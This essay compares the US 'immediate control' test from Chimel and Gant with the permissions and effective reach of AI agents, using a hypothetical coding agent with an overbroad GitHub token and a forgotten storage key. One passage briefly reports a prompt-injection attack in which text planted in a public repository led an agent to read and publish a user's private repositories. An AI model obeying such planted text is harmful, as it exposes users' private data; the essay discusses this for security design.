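# Reachability as a scope limit: the Chimel and Gant "immediate control" test and the permissions of AI agents

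## Background: warrantless searches and agent permissions

Search incident to arrest is a rule of US constitutional law that lets police search a person they arrest, and things close by, without a warrant. Broadly, officers may look only where the arrested person could reach a weapon or evidence to destroy. AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through software tools, also need limits. Engineers usually set these with permissions, which are the accesses that a system's rules expressly grant, and with the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Arrest law instead bases its limit on what a particular person could in fact reach, and it is an open question how well a limit of that kind would work for software.

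### Warrants and searches on arrest

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a search occurs when the government obtains information by physically intruding on a protected area, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A seizure of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it.

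A warrant is a judge's written order authorising officers to search, seize or arrest; the Heritage Foundation's *The Warrant Clause* uses the older term "judicial writ". To get one, police must swear to facts that show probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the place to search and the persons or things to seize, so its scope is fixed in writing before the search begins. A warrant to look for a stolen car in a garage does not allow officers to read the letters in a desk. In this respect a warrant is like a software permission, because someone with authority wrote down the access beforehand and anything the text leaves out is off limits.

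In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its long-standing rule that searches without prior approval from a judge or magistrate are unreasonable, and therefore unlawful, "subject only to a few specifically established and well-delineated exceptions". One exception is search incident to arrest, which the Court first acknowledged in 1914. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court in *Riley v. California* (2014), called the label "exception" "something of a misnomer", because police search people on arrest far more often than they search with a warrant.

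The exception exists because a person under arrest may reach for a weapon, or may swallow, hide or burn evidence. The Supreme Court of the United States has held that the scope of the search must match those two risks. *Chimel v. California* (1969) therefore limits the search to the person and the area within his or her "immediate control". For the same reason, *Gant* holds that police may not search a car under this exception once they have secured its recent occupant out of reach of it, unless they have reason to expect evidence of the offence inside.

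Courts took a while to settle on this. According to Justia's *Search Incident to Arrest*, an annotated history of the doctrine, searches of the arrested person caused little controversy, and the disputes were over how far beyond the person officers could search. In 1947 the Supreme Court approved the search of a four-room apartment based on an arrest there. A year later it reversed a conviction after a raid on a distillery because the officers had had time to get a warrant but hadn't. If an arrest alone could justify searching a whole apartment, police could avoid the warrant requirement by choosing to arrest people at home.

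*The Moving Property Problem in Fourth Amendment Law*, a law review article, gives an example in which the rules for searching the same bag depend on where it is when police arrest its owner. If the owner is carrying the bag, police can search it without any further cause. If it is more than a few feet away, they need a warrant. If it is in the owner's car, they need probable cause but no warrant.

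### Agents, tools, memory and access

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work with computer systems on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. The model can only request an operation, by naming the tool and supplying the inputs. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then produces its next request, until the task is finished or something stops the loop. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent has to search the mailbox, retrieve messages and write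 to the disk, although the user did not list any of these steps as operations to authorise.

An agent has file access if at least one of its tools can read or change files, whether in a single folder or across a disk. A shell gives the agent broader access because it is a command line through which the agent can start other programs. Those programs run with all the rights of the user's account unless the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its permissions) confines the shell.

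Memory is text that the software keeps after a task ends and supplies to the model in later tasks. It can hold a harmless note on how to run a project's tests, or a password that happened to be in a file. Memory is separate from the agent's context, which is the working text of one session.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to get access. A user can delegate their own access to it, or an organisation can give it an identity of its own. Delegation is simple to set up. The agent may run as a program under the user's account, so that the operating system treats its actions as the user's, or it may hold a token, a string of characters that an online service accepts in place of a password. Industry guidance recommends a dedicated identity with a specific scope for each agent. Parkinson and colleagues consider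 this hard to achieve for general-purpose agents, because the same agent may summarise a document and later repair a server, and permissions that cover both tasks are broader than either task needs.

This difficulty is smaller for phone apps. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an Android app generally has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose permissions in advance and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has only a request in ordinary language. Their example is an instruction to comment that the work is done on a certain issue (a discussion thread about a bug or a planned change) on GitLab, a code-hosting service. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the instruction. If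 the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change again, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers.

An agent can ask the user for permission each time, but people tire of being asked. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure suggests that prompts are a weak barrier to bad requests, though it doesn't show that the approvals were mistaken, since most requests may have been reasonable.

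A permission screen may also cover only some of the ways to a resource. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents to see how users could control them (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026). In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that a permission policy covered. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser, and ChatGPT freely did things there that needed permission locally, such as opening the same Gmail mailbox.

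Separate words help distinguish what a system's rules grant an agent from what the agent can actually access. Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one repository. They use "effective authority" for all the operations an agent can cause a system to perform at a given time, directly or through the credentials and tool servers available to it. A plainer word for this is "reach", meaning everything a person or agent can in fact access at a given moment, directly or through further steps. An agent's reach can exceed its permissions, and the gap may be large even when each permission looks sensible on its own.

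### The repository agent

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding agent to fix one bug in one code repository, which holds a project's files and the record of changes to them. The repository is on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The agent needs three tools: one to read a file, one to edit a file, and one to propose the change for the project's maintainers to review.

This repository agent has much more than that. The user, who is also the operator here, has given it a GitHub token that works for all 25 repositories the user can access. It also has a shell on the user's laptop, a memory that persists between tasks, and an email tool. A file in the laptop's home directory, the folder for the user's own files, contains a key to a cloud-storage account. The user never meant the agent to have that key and has probably forgotten that the file exists. The agent can still read the file through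 the shell, and a program that presents the key to the storage service gets access to the account.

The number 25 is made up, but the arrangement is plausible. Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a coding assistant is connected to GitHub with an older and broader type of token. The token opens every repository that the user can get into, and the assistant has about 40 tools to use there, including 16 that can make changes. The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools. They also mention a reported attack in which a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads as part of its work acts as a command. A token that could only read the one repository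 would have prevented the attack, but it would have been useless for the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires changes to the code.

If reach set the limit for the repository agent, a crude reading would let the agent use whatever it can get at, including all 25 repositories and the storage key as well as the file that contains the bug. That is hardly a limit. In arrest law, the police carry out the search, but the reach that counts is the arrested person's. That reach is a measure of danger, and it determines how far the officers' precautions may go. Read this way, a reachability limit would identify the storage key as a danger, although the key is not on any list of what the user granted. The question is what a limit based on reach would allow and what it would catch.

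### An analogy, not a rule of law

The Fourth Amendment does not answer that question, because it binds the government, not the permissions that a company or a private user gives to software. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024) quotes Justice Alito as saying that "it does not apply to private actors." A federal appeals court concluded, in an opinion available on Justia, that courts therefore need not exclude evidence from a private search merely because nobody had a warrant. A private employer that carelessly gives an agent an access token may have broken a contract or a privacy statute, but it has not carried out an unreasonable search in the constitutional sense. If police used an agent to go through a suspect's files, the amendment would govern that search as it governs others.

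No court decision or paper appears to apply the arrest test to the permissions of AI agents. Conclusions about agents drawn from *Chimel* and *Gant* are therefore analogies without legal authority, and they hold only as far as the two situations are alike. The word "reach" can also mislead, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to describe the Fourth Amendment's structural limit, where it refers to whom the amendment binds rather than what an arrested person could grab.

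Legal writing on AI and the Fourth Amendment has mostly dealt with questions other than agent permissions. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 paper covers police access to people's chatbot histories and the use of AI in surveillance, chiefly in automated licence-plate readers. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* comes closer, arguing that the amendment's text, history and philosophical background support protection against intrusive surveillance by private actors as well as the state, "whether human or robotic". If courts accepted that argument, a company could face constitutional limits on what its devices gather about the people around them, but it would still be unsettled how much of a user's laptop the user's own agent should be able to access.

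## Immediate control: the test in Chimel and Gant

In the 1940s the Supreme Court used the phrase "immediate control" to approve searches of rooms and cabinets that the arrested person could not have reached, because "control" then meant something closer to possession. Since 1969 the phrase has referred to the area that an arrested person could reach. This change turned a very wide power to search into a narrow one, and the justices were still arguing over the details forty years later.

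### Control as possession

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Harris v. United States* (1947) arose from a forged cheque for $25,000. Five FBI agents went to George Harris's four-room apartment in Oklahoma City with two warrants for his arrest but no search warrant. They arrested him in the living room, handcuffed him, and searched for about five hours, one agent to a room. They were looking for two cancelled cheques stolen from an oil company and any tools used in the fraud. They apparently never found the cheques. Towards the end, an agent tore open a sealed envelope from a bedroom drawer and found military draft cards that Harris had no right to hold. His conviction rested on those cards, which were unrelated to the forged cheque.

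The Court upheld the search. Harris had exclusive possession of the apartment, so his control "extended quite as much to the bedroom" as to the room where the agents arrested him. The handcuffs made no difference to this reasoning. The search was limited by what the agents were looking for, but a cheque can be hidden in a drawer. In *Federal Law of Search and Seizure as an Incident to Lawful Arrest*, Berry and Frost (1947) read the Court's cases as allowing a search of the entire premises if the arrested person controlled them.

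The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Rabinowitz* (1950) concerned a stamp dealer with a one-room office. His stamps were genuine but had forged overprints, the extra lettering that made used copies valuable to collectors. Officers had an expert's report on the forgeries a week before they obtained an arrest warrant, but they never asked for a search warrant. They searched his desk, safe and file cabinets for about an hour and a half and seized 573 stamps.

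The Court approved this too, partly because the room was small and under the dealer's "immediate and complete control". It also said that the legality of a search depended on "the total atmosphere of the case", not on whether the officers could have got a warrant, and so overruled the contrary part of the 1948 distillery decision. Such a standard gives very little guidance to an officer before a search or to a judge reviewing it afterwards.

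### Chimel: control as reach

In September 1965, three police officers came to Chimel's house in Santa Ana, California, with a warrant to arrest him for burgling a coin shop. His wife let them in, and they waited ten or fifteen minutes for him to come home from work. They handed him the warrant and asked to "look around". He refused, but they told him that the arrest entitled them to search anyway. They searched the whole three-bedroom house, including the attic, the garage and a small workshop. In two rooms they had his wife open drawers and move the contents from side to side. The search lasted between 45 minutes and an hour, and the officers took coins, medals and tokens that the prosecution used at his trial.

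The California courts thought the arrest warrant was defective but the arrest was lawful, because the officers had enough information to justify it. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was lawful but held that the search was unconstitutional. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, started from the two dangers that justify the exception, a weapon and the loss of evidence. Both extend a little beyond the person's clothes and pockets, since a gun on a table or in a drawer in front of the person can be as dangerous to the officer as one in a coat. So officers may search the person and the area "within his immediate control", which the Court now defined as the area from which he "might gain possession of a weapon or destructible evidence".

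Beyond that area neither danger exists, and officers need a search warrant unless some other exception applies. The warrant requirement covers other rooms, as well as desk drawers and other closed places in the room of the arrest that the person could not reach. Under this test, whether officers may search a drawer depends on where the arrested person is in relation to it, regardless of who owns the desk.

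The *Chimel* majority wrote that once a search goes past the area of reach, no "consideration relevant to the Fourth Amendment suggests any point of rational limitation". The state had argued that it is reasonable to search a man's house when the police arrest him in it. Stewart replied that this argument expressed a feeling about acceptable police conduct and could not be confined. If it is reasonable to search the house when the police arrest him inside, it is hard to explain why it would be less reasonable when they arrest him on the front lawn or just down the street, and some lower courts had already approved such searches. The Court could not separate the cases by size either. *Rabinowitz* involved one room, *Harris* four and *Chimel* a house, but the reasoning that justified the first search would justify the last.

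The older rule also gave police a reason to make arrests at home. If the officers had arrested Chimel at work, they would have needed a warrant to search his house. The Court did not find that they had chosen his home for this reason, and one officer testified that they had wanted to spare Chimel trouble at his workplace. Stewart quoted Judge Learned Hand's complaint in a 1926 case that under such a rule a person's papers are "safe only so long as one is not at home".

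Justice White dissented, joined by Justice Black (text on FindLaw). He counted four major shifts in the law here over fifty years and called the new decision "an untimely fifth". He agreed that searching things within the person's immediate reach is almost always reasonable, and that the two dangers do not justify searching further. But he argued that an arrest is often an emergency of a different kind. The police had good reason to think that the stolen coins were in the house, and Chimel had all but confessed to a neighbour and to the shop's owner. White thought Chimel's wife would very likely have removed the coins if the officers had taken him away and come back later with a warrant. Leaving an officer behind to follow her about would have invaded her privacy almost as much as a search. He would therefore have let officers search the place of arrest whenever they had probable cause, and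 let a court review the search soon afterwards.

Justice White was worried about what people other than the arrested person could reach. This is a real gap in the majority's test, which measures one person's reach and leaves everyone else's to other exceptions. The majority replied in a footnote that a top-to-bottom search of a house is not a minor addition to an arrest, and that the Fourth Amendment is meant to prevent unlawful searches as well as remedy them later. The footnote doesn't address what Chimel's wife could reach. But the police had the arrest warrant by 10.39 that morning, and they had most of a day to ask for a search warrant as well.

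### Belton: a fixed rule for cars

Courts found it harder to apply a test based on what someone could reach to cars than to a person standing beside a desk. The Supreme Court addressed the problem in *New York v. Belton* (1981), whose opinions FindLaw reproduces. A state trooper, alone, stopped a speeding car with four men in it on the New York Thruway. He smelled burnt marijuana and saw on the floor an envelope of a type he associated with the drug. He ordered the men out, arrested them, patted them down and stood them in four separate places so that they could not touch one another. He had only one set of handcuffs, so he left them all unrestrained. Then he searched the car and found cocaine in the zipped pocket of Belton's jacket on the back seat.

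New York's highest court ruled the search unlawful because nobody could still reach the jacket. The Supreme Court reversed. Stewart, again writing for the majority, said that lower courts had been reaching opposite results on much the same facts, and that no workable definition of "immediate control" had emerged for the inside of a car that the arrested person had just left. An officer at the roadside has little time to weigh interests and no training as a judge. If nobody can tell how a court will apply the principle, officers don't know how far they may search and drivers don't know what the Constitution protects.

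The Court therefore treated everything inside the passenger compartment as within an arrested occupant's reach, because such things are "in fact generally, even if not inevitably" reachable. After lawfully arresting an occupant, an officer could search the whole compartment and any container in it, open or closed, including the glove compartment, luggage and clothing. An officer could search even a container too small to hold a weapon, a point the Court took from *United States v. Robinson*, a 1973 case about searching the person. The rule did not cover the boot (the "trunk" in the opinion). The Court stressed in a footnote that the rule did not alter *Chimel*.

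There is a serious case for a rule like this. Officers who judge each arrest separately, sometimes under great pressure, will make mistakes, and different judges will treat the same conduct differently. A fixed rule also leads to errors, since it permits some searches where the person could reach nothing. But people can learn it in advance, and an officer can apply it by looking at whether the jacket was in the passenger compartment. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the rule's generalisation is true and how much harm the rule does when it is false. Software permissions involve a similar trade-off. The repository agent's GitHub token works for all 25 repositories on every task because the operator settled its scope beforehand and nobody reconsiders it for each bug.

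Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the generalisation was false on the facts of the case itself, since the four men were outside the car and none of them could have reached the jacket. He called the rule a "fiction" and doubted that it was even clear. He asked whether it would permit a search five minutes after the suspect left the car, or three hours after, and whether the "interior" included a locked glove compartment, the space inside a door panel, or the back of a hatchback. An officer in doubt under *Chimel* could go back to the purpose of the search and ask whether the suspect might get hold of a weapon. Brennan listed facts that would help, such as the number of officers and suspects, the kind of restraint, and how easily the person could get into a particular container. That purpose could not guide an officer in doubt under *Belton*, because the rule no longer depended on it.

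White also dissented. In *Chimel* he had supported wide searches, but only where police had probable cause, and *Belton* let them open a briefcase without any suspicion about its contents.

### How often a restrained person gets to a weapon

Over the next two decades officers commonly handcuffed drivers, locked them in a patrol car and then searched their vehicles. O'Connor (2004), in *Thornton v. United States*, wrote that lower courts now seemed to treat the search as "a police entitlement", without regard to the two reasons for it. In that case, a police officer in Norfolk, Virginia, noticed that Marcus Thornton's number plates belonged to another car. Thornton parked and got out before the officer could stop him. The officer found drugs in his pocket, handcuffed him and put him in the back of the patrol car, then searched Thornton's car and found a handgun under the driver's seat.

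Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion upheld the search and extended *Belton* to people who had left their cars before the police approached. He conceded that Thornton probably could not have reached under the seat once he was outside, but he concluded that the need for a clear rule, which would not vary with "differing estimates" of what was in reach, justified the search.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but rejected the reasoning. In his concurrence, as published on FindLaw, he tested the claim of danger against the government's own evidence, which was seven cases in thirteen years in which people who were, or had been, in handcuffs attacked officers with weapons. In three of them the weapon was hidden on the person, whom police may search anyway. In three more the person seized the officer's own weapon, which no search of a car could have prevented. The seventh person jumped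 out of a squad car, ran through a forest to a house and hit an officer on the wrist with a fireplace poker. None of the seven had gone back to his own car. Scalia suggested that anyone who feared Thornton would do so was imagining a suspect "possessed of the skill of Houdini and the strength of Hercules", a phrase he borrowed from an earlier judge.

The seven cases come from a government brief rather than a survey, and there may have been others that nobody recorded. Officers also routinely searched cars after arrests, so they may have removed some of the weapons that an escaped prisoner would have gone back for. Still, roadside arrests are very common, and the government had good reason to produce an example if it had one. The list is decent evidence that the danger is rare once a person is handcuffed in a police car. It has no bearing on an arrest like Belton's, in which one officer faced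 four unrestrained men.

Another argument for these searches was that an officer who could have searched the car at the moment of arrest should not lose the chance by sensibly securing the suspect first. Scalia replied that this assumes the search must happen one way or another. He reasoned that only necessity justifies the exception for searches on arrest, so if safe practice removes the necessity, police should follow the safe practice "and not conduct the search". Five years later, the Court decided *Gant* on this point of disagreement.

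### Gant: reach at the time of the search

In August 1999, police in Tucson, Arizona, were at a house linked to drug sales by a tip when Rodney Gant drove up. They knew that his driving licence was suspended and that there was a warrant for his arrest because of it. He parked, got out and shut the door. An officer called to him, met him ten to twelve feet from the car, and immediately arrested and handcuffed him. The police had already locked two other people in the only patrol cars at the scene, so the officer called for another car and locked Gant in it. Two officers then searched Gant's car and found a gun, and cocaine in a jacket pocket. One of them was later asked why they had searched the car and answered, "Because the law says we can do it."

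The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the law did not. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, limited searches based on the *Chimel* dangers to cases in which, when officers search the car, the arrested person is still "unsecured" and close enough to reach into the passenger compartment. The word "unsecured" matters as much as the distance, because a person can be a few feet from a car and still be unable to get into it. When Gant's car was searched, five officers were present, and the three people under arrest were handcuffed in separate patrol cars. Arizona did not seriously dispute that Gant could no longer reach his car.

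The result depends largely on when reach is measured. When the officer called out to him, Gant was unrestrained and a few steps from the car, so one could argue that he might have got back to it. By the time of the search, he clearly could not have.

Stevens did not claim to overrule *Belton*. He read it as settling how much of a car officers may search when the person can get into it, which is still the whole compartment and the containers in it. He thought it left open whether they may search when the person can't. Officers therefore have to establish that the person could reach the compartment before they rely on *Belton*'s rule. In a footnote, the majority accepted that such access would be "the rare case", since police have many ways to secure people safely.

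### Relevance as a separate ground

*Gant* also permits a search that does not depend on reach. Officers may search the passenger compartment when they reasonably believe that it contains "evidence relevant to the crime of arrest", even if the person is handcuffed and far from the car. The idea comes from Scalia's opinion in *Thornton*, where he argued that the Court should stop describing car searches as a safety measure and admit that they were for gathering evidence, as many searches had been before *Chimel*. He cited older authorities, including an 1872 treatise on criminal procedure.

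The offence largely determines whether police may search the car for evidence. Police who arrest someone for possessing drugs may well expect to find more in the car, so the searches in *Belton* and *Thornton* would still have been lawful on this ground. But police cannot expect to find evidence of driving on a suspended licence in a jacket on the back seat.

The majority admitted that this ground "does not follow from *Chimel*" and rested it on "circumstances unique to the vehicle context", but did not say much about what these were. Justice Alito's dissent fairly asked why "reason to believe" should be enough when searches for evidence normally need probable cause, and why officers may look for evidence of the offence of arrest but not of some other offence. He also asked why, if reach is irrelevant, the search should stop at the passenger compartment, a boundary that *Belton* had chosen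 because occupants could reach it. *Gant* leaves these questions largely unanswered. A comparison with other limits on access should keep the two grounds separate, because only the first depends on what a person could do, while the second depends on what a place probably contains.

### Alito's objections

Alito objected mainly that the majority had overruled *Belton* without good reason while denying that it had done so. Police academies had taught the rule for more than a quarter of a century, and officers had relied on it in good faith in many searches. He argued that the rule was also workable. Its limits were sometimes unclear, but the new test would bring back the case-by-case judgements that *Belton* was meant to end. He also argued that circumstances had not changed since *Belton* was decided in 1981, when everybody already knew that a handcuffed person in a patrol car was unlikely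 to get back to his own vehicle.

He also thought the majority had misread *Chimel*, in which the Court never specified when to measure reach. Police had handcuffs in 1969, and the safe course is to secure a person before searching. If reach counted only at the time of the search, the exception would hardly ever apply, so he reasoned that the Court must have meant reach at the time of arrest. Measuring it at the time of the search would also give an officer who wanted to search what a federal appeals court had called "a perverse incentive" to leave the person where he was still dangerous.

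Stevens answered that the Court had never kept an unconstitutional police practice alive just because it was established. Officers who had relied on the old reading would be immune from lawsuits over past searches. He denied that the broad reading was as clear as its defenders said. Courts disagreed about how close to the car the arrest had to be, and about whether officers could begin or continue a search after the arrested person had left the scene. One court had applied *Belton* to someone police caught fifty feet from the vehicle. The broad reading also let police open every purse and briefcase in a car because of a traffic offence. Stevens thought police did not need that power, because other exceptions let them search a car when a dangerous person might get back to a weapon in it or when they have probable cause. Eight states had already rejected the broad reading under their own constitutions.

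Neither side offered a perfectly clear rule. *Belton* was easier to apply in ordinary cases, though unusual ones could be hard. But by then the arrested person in an ordinary case could reach nothing, so the rule was usually wrong about the danger that was supposed to justify it. Alito's point that the exception would rarely apply is an objection only if officers should regularly be able to use it, and they shouldn't if the search is a response to a danger that is rarely present.

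His point about incentives is harder to dismiss, and Scalia shared it. Scalia joined the majority only so that there would be a majority rule, and warned that its test gave officers a reason to leave a scene unsecured, at least when the suspect did not seem dangerous. In *Thornton* he had suggested that a court could partly remedy this by holding a search unreasonable if the officer had created the danger in order to search. A judge would then have to decide why the officer had delayed using handcuffs, which is often hard to prove. Any test that ties one party's powers to what another person can reach has this weakness if the first party controls the restraints, because that party can widen its powers by leaving them off.

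### The conditions of the test

Apart from the relevance ground, a search of the area around an arrested person must meet the following conditions. Officers need a reasonable basis for thinking that the person might reach the place they search, but they do not have to be certain about any of the conditions.

- Whose reach: the arrested person's. What the officers themselves can get at is irrelevant. Brennan's dissent in *Belton* would also have counted the person's confederates, but the definition in *Chimel* refers only to the person under arrest.
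- Reach to what: a weapon, or evidence that the person could hide or destroy. In a building this means the space around the person, including a drawer close by. In a car it means the whole passenger compartment and the containers in it, but not the boot.
- At what time: for a car, when the officers search it, taking account of any handcuffs, locked doors and guards at that point. The majority in *Gant* was deciding a case about vehicles. Alito could see no logical reason why the same timing should not apply to every arrest.
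- For which purpose: to protect the officers, and to stop the person from hiding or destroying evidence. A wish to find more evidence is not enough, however likely it is that the evidence is there.

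## What counts as being able to reach: restraint, timing and bags

Courts can agree on the facts of an arrest and still disagree about whether the arrested person could reach a bag. They have to decide how much a handcuffed person can do, and whether to judge reach at the time of the arrest or of the search. They also have to decide whether the bag counts as part of the "person", because police may search an arrested person automatically, regardless of what that person can reach. Since *Gant*, lower courts have disagreed on these points mainly in cases about backpacks, purses and other things people carry.

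### What a handcuffed person can do

In *United States v. Davis* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings do not bind the other circuits, held that a handcuffed man could not reach his nearby backpack. Police had chased Davis until he got stuck in a swamp. He came out when they ordered him to, dropped the backpack and lay down on his stomach. According to Wynn's opinion for the court, police searched the bag while he lay there with his hands cuffed behind him. Several officers were also holding him at gunpoint, according to *Purses, Fanny Packs, Backpacks, and Duffel Bags*, a UNC School of Government post for North Carolina lawyers. Denning, in a commentary also titled *United States v. Davis*, points out that he could easily have reached the bag before the officers restrained him. The bag was in much the same place throughout, so distance had little to do with the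 result.

In *Horsley* (2024) the same court again treated a handcuffed person as secured, this time because several officers were present. But in *Ferebee* (2020) it had been less confident that handcuffs were enough. Ferebee was standing, and the court thought he "still could walk around somewhat freely" and might easily have dashed for his backpack. The Eighth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Perdoma* (2010), where officers held a handcuffed man close to his bag while they searched it.

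*Ferebee* is weaker authority on reach than that reasoning suggests. *United States v. Quentin Ferebee* (Traxler, 2020) records an officer's testimony that Ferebee had said the backpack was not his. A person who disowns a bag generally loses the right to object when police open it. In *State v. Allman*, West Virginia's highest court later said the ruling rested on Ferebee's disowning the bag (Justice Ewing, 2025, reprinted in *Appendices* to the state's petition for review). If that explanation is right, the Fourth Circuit's remarks about what Ferebee could reach were unnecessary to its decision.

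The Third Circuit's threshold is a "reasonable possibility" that the person could get something out of the bag. In *Shakir* (2010), it found that possibility and allowed officers to search a gym bag that a man had dropped on the floor, although he was in handcuffs with officers on either side of him. In *Matthews* (2013), it held that there was no such possibility for a man handcuffed in a locked police car. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by Rubenstein, Lucey and colleagues, cites both cases in a request for the US Supreme Court to hear the appeal of Patrick Scullark, whose case concerned a fanny pack (a small bag worn on a belt).

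The Tenth Circuit set a stricter standard for the police in *Knapp* (2019). The defendant stood next to an officer with her hands cuffed behind her back, and two more officers were close by. Her purse was closed and several feet behind her, and the officers had kept control of it since they handcuffed her. The court thought it unreasonable to believe that she could get into it. She had told the officers before they opened the purse that it contained a pistol, but the pistol's presence didn't make her any more able to use it.

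None of these courts requires officers to be certain that the person could reach the bag. They seem to differ over how small a chance is enough. The cases are partly consistent if one counts how many things would have had to go wrong for the police. Davis would have had to get off his stomach under drawn guns, bring his hands round and undo a zip. Ferebee needed only a few steps to reach his bag, though he would still have been handcuffed. *Shakir* and *Knapp* are harder to reconcile, since both defendants were handcuffed and under close guard.

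Police experience enters these cases mostly as testimony about what can happen. In *Allman*, the trial judge relied on a sergeant's testimony that prisoners can sometimes work their cuffed hands from back to front. This surely happens, but a court also needs some idea of how often, and the evidence on that is thin. None of the seven attacks that Justice Scalia reviewed in *Thornton* involved a person who had gone back to his own car, which suggests that courts should be slow to assume exceptional feats.

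The repository agent raises a similar problem, although the arrest cases don't govern it. To get into the cloud-storage account, the agent would have to find the forgotten file, read the key and run a program that uses it. Each step is possible, so whether the account is within the agent's reach depends on whether "reach" covers everything possible or only what is reasonably likely.

### The moment of arrest or the moment of the search

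Under *Gant*, courts judge reach at the time of the search, at least for cars. The Fourth Circuit applied the same timing to backpacks in *Davis*, because the Supreme Court had taken its reasoning in *Gant* from *Chimel*, a case about a house. The Ninth Circuit read *Gant* the same way in *Cook* (2015), and the Third Circuit saw "no plausible reason" to confine the rule to cars. The Eighth Circuit in *Perdoma* and Colorado's highest court in 2012 instead read *Gant* as limited to vehicles.

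The difference matters because officers usually restrain people before searching their things. In *Northrop v. Trippett* (6th Cir. 2001), a man took a duffel bag off his shoulder and put it down when he noticed officers approaching. The court upheld the search even though he could no longer reach the bag, because it had been within his immediate control close to the time of his arrest. Davis, who dropped his backpack moments before the police handcuffed him, would probably have lost under that rule.

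Well before *Gant*, some courts assessed reach at the time of the search. In *Canas* (1999), a man stood about four feet from an unzipped bag on a motel nightstand when police pulled him out of the room and arrested him. They then went back in and searched the bag. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the arrest did not justify the search because he was outside the room by then.

*Allman* shows why the choice matters. One evening in June 2022, a police sergeant in Parkersburg, West Virginia, looked through an open garage door and recognised Michael Allman, who was wanted on a warrant. Six to eight other people were inside. Allman walked between two parked cars, crouched, and seemed to get rid of something from his waistband. He set his backpack down behind another vehicle and walked to meet the sergeant halfway. He kept turning round as the sergeant tried to handcuff him, and the sergeant pushed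 him against a car to get the handcuffs on. Meanwhile, another man came up and tried to claim the backpack.

The sergeant took Allman and his backpack outside and put the bag on the front of his patrol car. At least one more officer arrived and found a loaded pistol between two parked cars, where Allman had crouched. The officers also found an empty holster on him. They then opened the bag and found drugs, digital scales and ammunition. At the time of the arrest, only one officer was present, along with a crowd, the bag was on the floor nearby, and the pistol was still between the cars. By the time of the search, at least two officers were present and Allman was standing with his hands cuffed behind his back.

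On 12 November 2025 the court held the search unlawful and threw out Allman's drug convictions. Ewing declined to decide whether *Gant* extends to bags and relied instead on West Virginia's own rule, also derived from *Chimel*, which covers the area under the arrested person's physical control. The state argued that the bag on the car was close to Allman. Ewing answered that the police had put it there, and that they cannot evade the Fourth Amendment by placing a container near the person they have arrested. If they were seriously worried, they could have moved the bag or shut Allman in a car while they applied for a warrant.

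This resembles the remedy that Scalia suggested in *Thornton* for officers who create a danger in order to search. It is easier to apply to an officer who carried a bag to his car than to one who was slow to handcuff a suspect, because nobody has to guess the first officer's motive. Measuring reach at the time of arrest doesn't remove the problem, because officers often choose when to arrest someone and could wait until the suspect picks up a bag.

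Allman also accepted that the police could take the backpack. He objected only to their opening it. Taking a bag away normally removes the danger that its owner will use or destroy what is inside, and officers can keep it closed while they ask for a warrant. That makes it hard to defend measuring reach at the arrest if the danger is the whole reason for the search. (The timing of a limit matters for software too, where an agent's permissions may outlast the task that needed them.)

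### Bags as part of the person

Courts that side with the police in these cases mostly avoid the question of reach by relying on *United States v. Robinson* (1973). In that case an officer took a crumpled cigarette pack from Robinson's coat pocket and opened it when Robinson could no longer reach it. The Supreme Court held that when police lawfully arrest someone and take them into custody, they may fully search the person, and that the search "requires no additional justification". Officers need not show that they were likely to find a weapon or evidence.

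A year later, in *Edwards*, the Court upheld a search of clothes taken from a man who was already in jail. He could no longer reach them, but police could have searched them when they arrested him, and the Court held that they could still do so later.

In *United States v. Chadwick* (1977), federal officers arrested suspected drug traffickers who had got off a train with a double-locked, 200-pound footlocker and put it in a waiting car. The officers took the footlocker to a federal building and opened it more than an hour after the arrests. The Court held this search unlawful. A search of luggage "not immediately associated with the person" is no longer part of the arrest once police have sole control of the luggage and the owner can no longer reach it to get a weapon or destroy evidence.

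A cigarette pack in a pocket counts as part of the person, but a heavy trunk doesn't. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a backpack does. The Tenth Circuit held in *Knapp* that the person includes clothing and things concealed in or under it, but not a handheld purse, because it is easy to separate from its owner. New Mexico's highest court followed *Knapp* in a case about a woman wearing her purse. Missouri's highest court likewise refused to treat a plastic bag as part of the woman holding it.

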